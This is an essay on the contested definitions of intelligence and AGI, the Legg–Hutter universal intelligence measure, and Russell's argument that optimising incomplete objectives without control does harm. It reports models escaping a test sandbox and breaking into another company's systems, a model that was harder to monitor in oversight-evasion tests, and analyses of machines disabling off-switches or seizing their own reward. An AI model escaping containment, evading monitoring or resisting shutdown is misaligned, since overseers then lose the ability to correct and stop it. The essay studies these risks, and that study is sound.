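# Undefined intelligence as a research goal: the competing definitions and the argument that pursuing one without control is dangerous

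## Why there is no agreed definition of intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with broad abilities comparable to a human's, and superintelligence means one that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly all domains. Several of the largest AI companies have made one or both their stated goal, although psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have argued over the meaning of "intelligence" for more than a century without agreeing on a definition. Some critics argue that developers who cannot say what they are building have no good way to notice when it is going wrong, and that this is likely to lead to harm.

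The lack of an agreed definition became news in September 2026. On 3 September OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. A few days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, according to Revell (2026) in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*.

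Neither Brockman nor Huang had a fixed meaning of AGI in mind. At the same briefing Brockman called it a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", now that nothing in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft depends on it. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took these remarks as a sign that AGI has become a marketing term. Days earlier OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called it "a very poorly defined term", which Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* presented alongside Brockman's remarks. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* pointed out that Huang had already announced AGI once that year on different grounds, the popularity of AI agents. According to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’*, he had treated the term as more or less meaningless shortly before the second announcement.

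OpenAI's charter reserves the term AGI for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a definition that Franzen (2026) quoted in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* when covering Astra's launch. But according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, the company's launch materials made no formal claim that Astra meets this definition. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman predicted that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold", a prediction about opinion that no measurement of Astra could confirm.

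The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on the subject, replied within the week. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observed that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence, and compared Astra's results with the varied tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. The Lovelace Test requires a system to create something that its designers cannot explain from the system's design. The coffee test, suggested by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to go into an average American home and make coffee. Nils Nilsson's employment test measures the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks, with success at eight counting as strong evidence of generality. For some of these tests, including Turing's imitation game, the Society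 could cite only results from earlier GPT models. It also distinguished Astra from a stronger internal OpenAI model that had just produced a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Astra only formalised and verified that proof.

The Society concluded that the published evidence does not yet show Astra to be AGI. The analyst firm Forrester classed the same model as an early form of competent AGI. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* compared the two verdicts. Forrester used its own criteria (learning, collaboration and tool-building), and conceded that Astra's learning lasts only for a session and that its collaboration is still unreliable. The two organisations seem to disagree about what would count as AGI rather than about how Astra behaves.

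### A century of attempts

The English psychologist Charles Spearman gave the subject a statistical footing in 1904. Spearman compared schoolchildren's marks in several subjects with their performance on simple sensory tests, and found that children who did well on one tended to do well on the others. He proposed that a single general factor, *g*, lay behind the pattern. In the simplest version of the model, a child's standardised score on test *i* is

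*xᵢ = aᵢg + sᵢ*

where *aᵢ* is the weight of the general factor in that test and *sᵢ* is whatever is peculiar to the test. If the peculiar parts are unrelated to one another and to *g*, the correlation between any two tests is simply *aᵢaⱼ*, so that one short list of weights accounts for a whole table of correlations.

The fit was impressive, but it did not establish what *g* is or whether it exists. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024), a study of the assumptions in definitions of AGI, restates the standard objection that factor analysis can show that a common cause is one possible explanation of the correlations, but does not rule out other causal structures. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson had built one such alternative by 1916. His model has no general ability. Each test draws on a sample of many small, independent abilities, and the scores correlate because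 the samples overlap.

In 1923 the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in the *New Republic* that "intelligence is what the tests test". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues read the line, which is often repeated as a joke about psychology, as expressing a worry that psychologists had defined intelligence by setting aside most of the word's ordinary meaning and keeping the part a test could measure. Psychologists could then confirm that the tests measured the right thing only by using more tests.

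Surveys of experts have not produced an agreed definition. In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* asked leading psychologists to define intelligence. Lewis Terman called it the ability to think abstractly, and Edward Thorndike called it the power of giving good responses from the standpoint of truth or fact. Others defined it as adjustment to one's surroundings or the capacity to learn. Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman repeated the survey in 1986 with about two dozen contributors, who gave about as many definitions. Both groups often mentioned reasoning and other higher mental processes. The later group also gave weight to people's knowledge and management of their own thinking, which the 1921 group had rarely mentioned.

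In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game instead of defining its terms. He argued that if the answer depended on how people commonly use the words, an opinion poll could settle it, which he thought absurd. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The machine does well if the interrogator often gets it wrong. Brockman told Stratechery that this paper first drew him to AI, and he accurately described Turing as replacing an ill-defined word with an "operational definition".

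The founders of AI neither adopted Turing's test as their goal nor agreed on another. Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* collects their formulations. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wanted the same scope of intelligence that we see in human action. John McCarthy sought methods of achieving goals that would be similar for a human, a Martian or a program. Marvin Minsky said that intelligence usually means the ability to solve hard problems. According to Wang, the field followed such intuitive conceptions and developed without a consensus on its overall objective, so researchers still disagree about milestones and benchmarks.

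The meaning of the later phrase "artificial general intelligence" has also changed. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 article on future technology. In 2002 Shane Legg independently suggested it to Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin as a title for their book about AI with broad abilities. Musser recounts in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a small group of researchers then used the term for their aim of reviving the field's original ambition. Many people now use it for what those researchers would have called superintelligence, or even for consciousness. In 2007 Legg and Marcus Hutter collected some 70 definitions of intelligence from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. A 2018 survey by Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis, which Wang cites, found hundreds.

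### What a definition is for

Some of this variety is harmless, because definitions serve different purposes. Wang separates dictionary definitions from working definitions. A dictionary definition describes how people already use a word, and a researcher can obtain one by survey. The dictionary definition of "artificial intelligence" is easy to give, since AI is whatever AI researchers have been doing. A working definition prescribes a use of the word to give a research project its objective. Its merit depends on how well it serves that purpose, even if other people use the word differently. An operational definition, which is narrower still, identifies a concept with the result of a stated test or measurement, as Turing's game does for thinking and as Boring's remark does, with some irony, for intelligence.

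What makes one working definition better than another? Wang borrows four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who drew them up in 1950 before offering a definition of probability:

1. Similarity. The definition should stay close to common usage. For intelligence this means that it must apply to a normal human being, must not rule out animals or machines in advance, and must not let in everything, since few people would call a sorting program intelligent.
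2. Exactness. It should draw a sharp boundary, or say how to determine a degree. A definition in terms of "mind" or "thinking" fails here unless someone defines those words first.
3. Fruitfulness. It should guide the work, above all by separating the features of human intelligence that a machine must have from those that its builders can ignore.
4. Simplicity. It should pick out a few essential features from which others follow.

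The criteria conflict with one another. Boring's formula is very simple and, given a set of tests, exact, but it gives a builder no guidance beyond raising the score. Turing's test is also fairly exact, but an intelligent being that did not converse like a person would fail it, so it fits poorly with the requirement to leave room for non-human minds. Brockman's standard in the Stratechery interview, a system that behaves as one would expect of "a real AI", is very close to common usage but sets no boundary around what counts as intelligent. Wang accepts that the final choice is a kind of weighted sum and that each researcher sets the weights, so two people could endorse all four criteria, score every candidate identically and still choose different definitions.

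Wang grants that a science need not begin with a definition. The boundaries of physics and chemistry formed gradually, and it would be unreasonable to suspend AI research until everyone agreed on one. But he adds that researchers cannot avoid choosing a definition. Even those who dismiss the debate have a working definition, which shows in their goals, methods and evaluations. The claim that AI companies pursue something undefined therefore needs qualifying. Most of them have definitions, though they may not have stated them or thought them through, and the definitions differ from one company to the next.

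### Why the disagreement lasts

There is no agreed definition of intelligence partly because the proposed definitions measure different things. Wang describes any agent by the sequences of its percepts *P*, internal states *S* and actions *A*. A human is then *H* = ⟨*P_H*, *S_H*, *A_H*⟩, a computer is *C* = ⟨*P_C*, *S_C*, *A_C*⟩, and a working definition of intelligence specifies the sense in which *C* ≈ *H*. Someone who wants to simulate the brain requires all three parts to match. Turing's test drops the condition on *S*, since only the replies count. Nilsson's employment test also relaxes the condition on *A*, because a machine may do a job in an unhuman way as long as the job gets done.

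When a machine's abilities are uneven, the choice of definition decides whether it counts as intelligent. The choice often matters less for people, because, as Spearman found, someone who does well on one mental test will probably do fairly well on the next, so changing the test changes the ranking less. Machines can be much more uneven. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else. Astra's results were mixed even within one company's tests. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra the same overall score as its predecessor, 61, but found it worse at customer support and at reasoning over long documents. Yet Astra had nearly saturated the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 in one of two test set-ups, a result that the benchmark's organisers decline to call AGI.

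The researchers whom Musser interviewed after the launch use different criteria for intelligence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks that AGI arrived several years ago with the first large language models, because they could do an open-ended range of tasks that nobody had directly trained them for. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, does not apply the term because a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the whole internet first. Goertzel finds Astra useful and fast but lacking a creative spark. Breadth, efficient learning and originality are all reasonable criteria, and a model may meet the first without the other two.

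The phrase "comparable to a human" also leaves open which human is meant. It could be an average adult, a professional working in their own field, or the best living expert in each field, though no one person is the best in more than a field or two. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a related objection to definitions that demand competence at everything, which ignore that most people don't have it. They contrast these definitions with the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield's emphasis on everyday flexibility, such as haggling at a market or bringing up a child. It is also unclear whether to assess individuals or groups, among both humans and machines. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares machines with individuals and with the combined intellectual capacity of humanity. The AGI Society had to decide whether a proof by one OpenAI model counted towards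 the intelligence of another.

Goertzel told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point," and he and his colleagues always expected machines to go past it. But generality and level are separate dimensions, so there is no single point to pass. A calculator is narrow but far above human level, while the first language models were broad but well below human level at most tasks. A system can pass human level in one field after another over many years, so the date it becomes "human-level" depends on how many fields an observer requires. Perhaps this is why Brockman, who once expected a moment on which everyone would agree, told Stratechery that it "hasn't played out like that at all".

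A final source of disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed on the yardstick and the test, because calling someone intelligent is partly praise. Philosophers use the term "thick concepts" for words that both describe and evaluate, such as "cruel" and "brave". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that intelligence is also a thick concept, that AGI inherits the problem, and that people who define it therefore make value choices, whether or not they notice. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, which implies that other work matters less. *Levels of AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind researchers, leaves out physical tasks, while the coffee test consists entirely of one. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think that even wanting a common vocabulary involves value choices. The DeepMind researchers want shared terms both to measure progress and to assess risks,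 and the best terms for one purpose may not suit the other.

In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), W. B. Gallie argued that some concepts, such as art and democracy, provoke genuine disputes that no argument or evidence will end. Each of these concepts names a valued achievement with several parts, which people rank differently, and each party knows that others contest its use of the word. Intelligence fits this description fairly well. Its parts (reasoning, learning, knowledge, inventiveness, good judgement) are much the same ones that the psychologists of 1921 and 1986 named and ordered differently.

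An example that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves use, health, shows a limit to the argument from praise. Health is also a thick concept, yet doctors agree on what counts as high blood pressure for the purpose of treatment, and revise the threshold from time to time, without needing a theory of the good life. Medicine has bodies with the standing to fix a convention and a clear purpose for fixing it, and AI lacks both. Nobody will discover the true definition of intelligence because the concept is value-laden, but that does not rule out people adopting one. Meanwhile, the praise attracts investment, which gives the people who use the word little reason to define it precisely. TechRadar noticed that Huang's post about the arrival of AGI also called for 400,000 more of Nvidia's processors.

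### The argument for danger

The claim that it is dangerous to pursue an undefined aim without control is an argument with several steps, and people who accept one of them may well reject another. Laid out in order, it runs:

1. The aim is undefined. AI companies pursue general intelligence or superintelligence, and there is no agreed account of what either is.
2. Developers therefore pursue the aim through substitutes, or proxies: quantities that they can measure, such as benchmark scores, in place of the thing they want.
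3. Strong optimisation of a substitute departs from what people want. This is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once someone makes it a target.
4. Nobody has adequate control over the process or its products.
5. So harm is likely.

OpenAI's charter contains a definition, so the first premise is false if it means that the companies have none at all. It is more plausible as a claim that the definitions differ and that each leaves open something its users need settled. The charter, for instance, does not say which work is economically valuable, which people a system must outperform, or by how much. The second premise follows less clearly from this weaker claim than the word "therefore" suggests. Even with an exact definition of literacy, a school may still have to rely on test scores. If developers would likewise use proxies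 for intelligence even after agreeing on a definition, the third and fourth premises would be just as worrying, and the missing definition would have contributed little to the harm.

The fourth premise hides an ambiguity of its own, because writers on AI use "control" for at least three things.

People control a running system when they can see what it is doing, correct it and stop it. Fried reports that OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor in evaluations of whether it could evade oversight, and that the company called the decline serious. In July 2026 OpenAI had disclosed that models under test had escaped from their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

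Developers control the pace of development to the extent that they can slow down or wait. OpenAI used some of this control when it delayed Astra's release to add safety tests. According to Live Science, it did so again when safety concerns led it to abandon the planned release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. But a company can't delay a competitor's model, so it may be reluctant to delay its own.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are concerned with society's control of the aim itself. They object that technical experts and large companies are deciding which kinds of machine intelligence are worth building, while the people most likely to suffer from the results have little say. They point to elected representatives and to citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group of ordinary people debates an issue, but do not propose a referendum on every question. They doubt that openness about design choices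 would be enough, since most people lack the expertise to use that information to develop a real alternative.

Control over running systems and public control over the research goal can fail separately. A company might control every system it runs while building something the public never wanted, and a system might escape its operators' control even if a parliament chose its aim after long debate. The lack of a definition is a bigger problem for public control over the goal, because legislators who want to permit, redirect or forbid the pursuit of AGI have to write down what they mean by it. An operator who wants to shut down a misbehaving model needs to know what it is doing and have a working switch, but doesn't need a theory of intelligence.

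## Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals

Legislators or developers who wanted to state the aim exactly could use the definition in *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007). Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers, identified what the main ones had in common, and expressed it as an equation. In words, the equation defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that perceives and acts, such as a person, a dog or a chess program. Its environment is whatever it perceives and acts on.

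### The case for the definition

Unlike other measures, the definition applies to anything that acts. An IQ score compares a person with other people, so it would be of little use for a machine far off the human scale, and Turing's test penalises minds that do not converse like people. Legg and Hutter ignore both how human an agent seems and what goes on inside it. They would call a gigantic look-up table intelligent if it performed well everywhere, and they think understanding or consciousness matters to the definition only if it measurably affects performance.

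The definition is also appealing because it can be stated exactly in mathematics. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) compares this to the history of temperature, energy and number, where defining a vague idea exactly moved a whole field forward. The definition does not have to list reasoning, planning or learning, because an agent needs all of them to do well in many environments. Hutter also argued that the lack of an agreed definition was holding AI back, which is less convincing now that the field has advanced so far without one.

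This definition suits the argument about danger mainly because, as Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) argue in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, it measures what matters for control. If two agents of very different intelligence share an environment and have conflicting goals, the more intelligent one will typically get its way. Someone who fears losing control to a machine has little reason to care whether it is creative or conscious, except to the extent that this helps it get its way.

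The word "typically" is important here, because an agent with a low overall score can still win a particular contest. Legg and Hutter give a very low score to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because it could only play chess, yet it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Similarly, a narrow system that excelled at breaking into computers might do great damage despite a low overall score. Everitt and colleagues could reply that the world as a whole is a broad environment, where any large goal requires many different skills. That seems right for a long conflict over many things, but less so for a short conflict over one.

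The definition also fits the way many researchers build AI. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually learns to act in ways that bring more reward. Legg and Hutter adopted this framework because it needs no shared language. An experimenter cannot explain a maze to a rat, but can reward the rat with food for getting through it.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, treats reinforcement learning as one case of what he calls the standard model of AI. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes this model: people supply an objective, and the machine finds actions that can be expected to achieve it. A route planner looks for the path with the lowest cost, and a reinforcement learner looks for the behaviour with the highest reward. Economists do much the same with utilities, statisticians with losses, and control engineers with costs.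 Russell traces the idea to Aristotle, who wrote that we deliberate about means and take the end for granted.

### The formula

Legg and Hutter give each agent a score, written with the Greek letter upsilon:

*Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)*

The sum runs over all environments *μ* that a computer could in principle simulate, including those that behave randomly. The terms have the following meanings.

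- *π* is the agent. Formally it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and chooses the next action. A person pressing keys would qualify.
- *μ* is an environment, which takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and earns a reward for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one. If they are heavily biased, an agent that keeps count can find this out and switch.
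- *V(π, μ)* is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which the total never exceeds 1.
- *K(μ)* is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A long random string has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string itself will do.
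- *2^(−K(μ))* is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

The weights are necessary because nobody can take a plain average over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter justify their choice by Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, if an intelligence test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the answer is 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits those numbers and gives 58. Since simple environments count for more, an agent does better on average if it assumes the world is simple until it learns otherwise. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights.

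Legg and Hutter's intelligence score rewards sensible choices, even though these do not always succeed. In one of their examples, a stranger lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and offers them to a player one at a time. An intelligent player soon learns to say "yes" to each. But the stranger secretly plans to shoot anyone who says "yes" in the thirteenth round, so a less intelligent player who misses the pattern might survive by luck. Such luck has little effect on the score because it is averaged over many environments.

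A simple learner that remembers which action paid best after each observation will outscore the chess computer Deep Blue, because almost every environment has some pattern that such a learner can exploit. The definition also covers people, but Legg and Hutter could not say how a person would score. Because much of the brain specialises in handling signals from human senses, they suggest that people might do no better than some learning algorithms. Everitt and colleagues said in 2018 that every AI of the time was less intelligent than humans by this definition, but they relied on its verbal form and did not compute any scores.

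The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI treats every computable environment as a possible description of the world and assigns simpler ones higher probability. As observations arrive, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then calculates the expected total reward of each course of action across the remaining environments, takes the first step of the best one, and repeats the process. It explores when it expects the information to lead to more total reward.

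No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate *K* in every case, and even if *K* were known, the planning would take far too long. Researchers therefore use AIXI as an ideal and build approximations. Hutter reports that one of these learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) argues that training a large language model to predict text is, in effect, a limited approximation of AIXI's prediction step, to which developers can then add planning. The paper treats this as some reason to think that current methods could reach superintelligence, but calls the argument inconclusive.

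Measuring the score is as hard as maximising it. Legg and Hutter suggested generating environments at random, testing an agent in each and weighting the results by program length. Legg and Veness (2011) set out to build a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, but warned that this was not straightforward because the measure can be computed only in the limit.

### How the ranking depends on the reference machine

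The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess is a very simple environment. Legg and Hutter fix the language by choosing a reference machine, an idealised computer that runs the programs. Switching to another machine changes the complexity of any object by no more than a constant number of bits, because a program of fixed length can translate between the two machines. Mathematicians often treat the choice as harmless for this reason, but *K* is an exponent in the formula, so a few extra bits can divide an environment's weight by a large factor.

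Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits on one machine and 3, 2 and 1 bits on another. Agent A excels in the first environment and earns nothing in the other two. Agent B does poorly in the first and perfectly in the others.

| | A's reward | B's reward | Weight on first machine | Weight on second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
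| Environment 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Environment 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| A's total score | | | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| B's total score | | | 0.475 | 0.775 |

A scores 0.5 to B's 0.475 on the first machine, but B scores 0.775 to A's 0.125 on the second. Neither agent's behaviour changes in any environment, and no environment's complexity changes by more than two bits.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that the choice of machine could change the relative intelligence of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that for a suitable choice of machine AIXI itself scores close to zero. They take the action AIXI would choose first and construct an environment that never gives any reward if an agent starts with that action, and always gives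 the maximum reward if it starts with any other. They then choose a machine that gives this environment 99% of the weight. AIXI therefore scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

A second construction gives almost any behaviour a high intelligence score. Leike and Hutter pick a policy that a computer can carry out, such as doing nothing. They add an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows this policy but never gives any reward again once the agent departs from it. If the machine gives this environment enough weight, doing nothing scores very close to the maximum. A version of AIXI that based its beliefs on this machine would also do nothing, unless it already expected very little reward from doing so. It would never discover that other actions go unpunished, because it would never try them. Leike and Hutter conclude that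 the intelligence score is "entirely subjective".

Prediction does not have this problem. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains that a bad choice of machine causes a predictor to make only a fixed number of extra mistakes, but that AIXI has no such guarantee. A predictor receives the right answer whatever it guessed, but an agent observes only the results of its own actions. Forcing the agent to explore more helps, but Leike and Hutter point out that it must then try actions already known to be very likely costly or dangerous.

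Leike and Hutter call the machines in their constructions unnatural, and their proof does not show that two sensible machines would rank Deep Blue and a broad learner differently. But nobody has said what makes a machine sensible. Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily other machines could simulate them, and found that the calculation had no stable solution. Another idea is to require that some standard machine can simulate the chosen one with a short program, but then someone has to choose the standard machine. The ranking is therefore least reliable when two agents have different strengths and similar overall ability, as is likely when people ask whether a machine has reached human level.

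Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, thinks the more basic fault is treating intelligence as a property of software alone. A program's success also depends on the hardware that turns its output into behaviour and on its surroundings, including the person who judges the result, so a change in either can make a successful program fail. Choosing a better reference machine would not solve this problem.

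Google DeepMind's researchers now use the definition more loosely. Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, call a system AGI if it matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. They call it superintelligent only if it reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. They say their use of the Legg–Hutter score is "not literal". They admit that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and that performance averaged over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems meant to be useful in ours. The formula supports their view that intelligence is a continuum with a theoretical upper end, but they set both thresholds by comparison with people.

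### What the score leaves blank

Even with an agreed reference machine, the formula would not determine which goals are worth achieving. Legg and Hutter say that the goal is implicit in the environment, which determines what earns a reward. One environment could reward the agent for curing a disease, and another could differ only in rewarding it for spreading the disease. A programmer could turn one into the other with a short instruction, so the two have almost the same complexity and almost the same weight. An agent with a top score would have to be good at both. The score therefore measures instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to whatever goals the agent is given.

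Leaving the goal unspecified is reasonable for a measure of ability. If a definition gave credit only for good aims, a cunning fraudster would count as unintelligent. Researchers can also specify the goal in more than one way. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces AIXI's rewards with a much wider class of utility functions, which assign a value to each possible course of events, and proves that an optimal policy still exists. Bennett notes that anyone who uses a definition of this kind accepts the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal.

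Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object that defining intelligence in terms of given goals leaves out much of what intelligence does, which is to find out which problems to solve. They also argue that no universal goal could fix this, because actions that serve some goals frustrate others. One could answer that choosing goals is a separate ability that deserves its own name, but someone still has to choose them. Legg and Hutter concede that the universe does not provide rewards, so in practice people must decide what to reward and build the mechanism that delivers the reward. People must also keep the agent away from that mechanism, because an agent that controlled its own reward could give itself the maximum forever, which Legg and Hutter compare to taking drugs.

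### How success can do harm

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell argues that a field that measures success by the achievement of objectives can succeed by that measure and still do great harm. His argument does not depend on Legg and Hutter's score, and he thinks machines' abilities are too uneven for any single scale of intelligence. But he starts from the same idea, that intelligence consists in acting so as to achieve one's objectives. This definition is reasonable for people, who are entitled to pursue their own objectives, but Russell thinks AI researchers were mistaken to apply it to machines.

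Russell argues that in the standard model, a more intelligent machine is a more powerful one, because power is the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. People give the machine its objective, but outside artificial settings such as a Go board, they can hardly ever specify everything they care about. A capable machine will therefore pursue an objective that differs from theirs. Russell compares this to stories in which a genie grants three wishes and the third is always to undo the first two. The machine may also try to stop anyone from interfering, since interference would leave its objective unachieved. It does not need to become conscious or acquire desires of its own to do this.

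To see how the harm arises, suppose a machine divides 10 units of resources between output and clean air. People need both, and they value the result at the amount of output multiplied by the amount of clean air. But whoever wrote the machine's objective counted only output.

| Output | Clean air | Score on the machine's objective | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
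| 8 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

If the machine starts with 2 units of output and can raise it only to 5, people are better off than before. A machine that can raise output to 10 leaves them with no clean air and a value of zero. The second machine is better at achieving the objective, and so more intelligent by the standard model's definition. Slides from a Berkeley course, *final lecture*, summarise this as "Smarter AI => worse outcome" and name the problem after King Midas, whose wish that everything he touched would turn to gold also turned his food to gold.

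*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) gives a general proof for models of this kind. If an objective always increases with the things it mentions but leaves others out, and the optimisation settles down, everything left out ends at its lowest possible level. How bad this is for people depends on how low that level is and how much they need what was omitted. If they cared only slightly about clean air, giving it up for more output might be worthwhile. Competition for resources also matters, because the machine would have no reason to reduce clean air if keeping it didn't lower output.

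The machine in this example would use up the air even if all its developers agreed on Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence and on a reference machine, because the objective they gave it was incomplete. The lack of a definition contributes to this harm only if it leads developers to write worse objectives than they otherwise would, and an exact definition that specifies no goals does not help them write better ones.

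Russell's usual real-life example is social media. A system designed to maximise clicks can learn what people like, but it can also make people more predictable by changing what they like. According to Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us*, such algorithms have pushed the political views of hundreds of millions of people towards extremes. The incentive is clear enough, but the size of the effect is harder to establish because people's views also respond to news, politicians and one another.

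People who notice a bad result can often correct the objective. Science Focus credits the mathematician Norbert Wiener with observing that badly chosen purposes were not a major risk while machines were stupid, because we could always reset them and try again. Russell's argument is strongest for machines that can prevent a reset or whose first mistake is irreversible. He calls a future in which machines take control "almost inevitable" under the standard model, which seems too strong for systems that people can test in advance and switch off. He accepts that the standard model works where people can completely state the objectives relevant to everything the machine can affect. The risk therefore largely depends on how much the machine can affect and whether people can still intervene when they see what they left out.

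*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) links the problem of specifying rewards to the principal–agent problem, long studied in economics, in which an employer must design incentives for someone whose actions are hard to observe. A salesperson on commission may neglect work that the commission does not reward. But most employees have a conscience and some idea of what the employer would object to, so they do not treat the contract as a complete list of what matters.

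### Machines that pursue our objectives

Russell wants to change the field's aim to building machines that are "beneficial to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve our objectives". *Human Compatible* sets out three principles for building them. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. The machine is initially uncertain what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour, including commands, requests, what people choose and what they leave alone.

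In what Russell calls an assistance game, a person and a robot both try to achieve what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. The robot begins with a range of guesses and revises them as it watches the person act. It may ask questions, and the person may deliberately teach it. If it does not know whether people care about some feature of the world, it has a reason to leave that feature alone. For example, a robot told only about output would not conclude that clean air was worthless.

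*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) applies the idea to shutdown. Suppose a robot thinks a plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to a person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If the robot goes ahead at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits, and the person knows whether the plan is good and will switch the robot off if it isn't, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot does best to leave the switch working, because a person who reaches for it gives the robot evidence that its plan is a mistake.

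This result depends on the person's judgement. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *p* in either case, waiting is worth 6 − 10*p*, and once *p* exceeds 0.4 the robot does better to go ahead without permission. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot never disables its switch if the person is fully rational, but that with a less rational person it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out what the robot will do for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and calls the original paper's assumptions about both typically unrealistic.

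The robot's uncertainty may also run out. Once it is sure that the plan is worth +10, it gains nothing by waiting, and any chance of human error makes waiting worse than acting. Russell acknowledges part of this problem, noting that if no further evidence about people's preferences can arrive, a machine can average over its remaining uncertainty and behave as if it had a fixed objective. A robot that defers because it expects to learn something will defer less as it learns more. This may be what people want if it has learned correctly, but if its model of them contains an error it cannot detect, it may override them while believing that it is helping.

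*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that uncertainty about the objective is only one of several things a safe machine needs. It treats shutdown as a special case of the assistance game and requires that the robot neither block the off switch nor press it of its own accord. The robot must also keep its preferences about its task independent of its preferences about the switch, so that valuing the task never gives it a reason to stay on.

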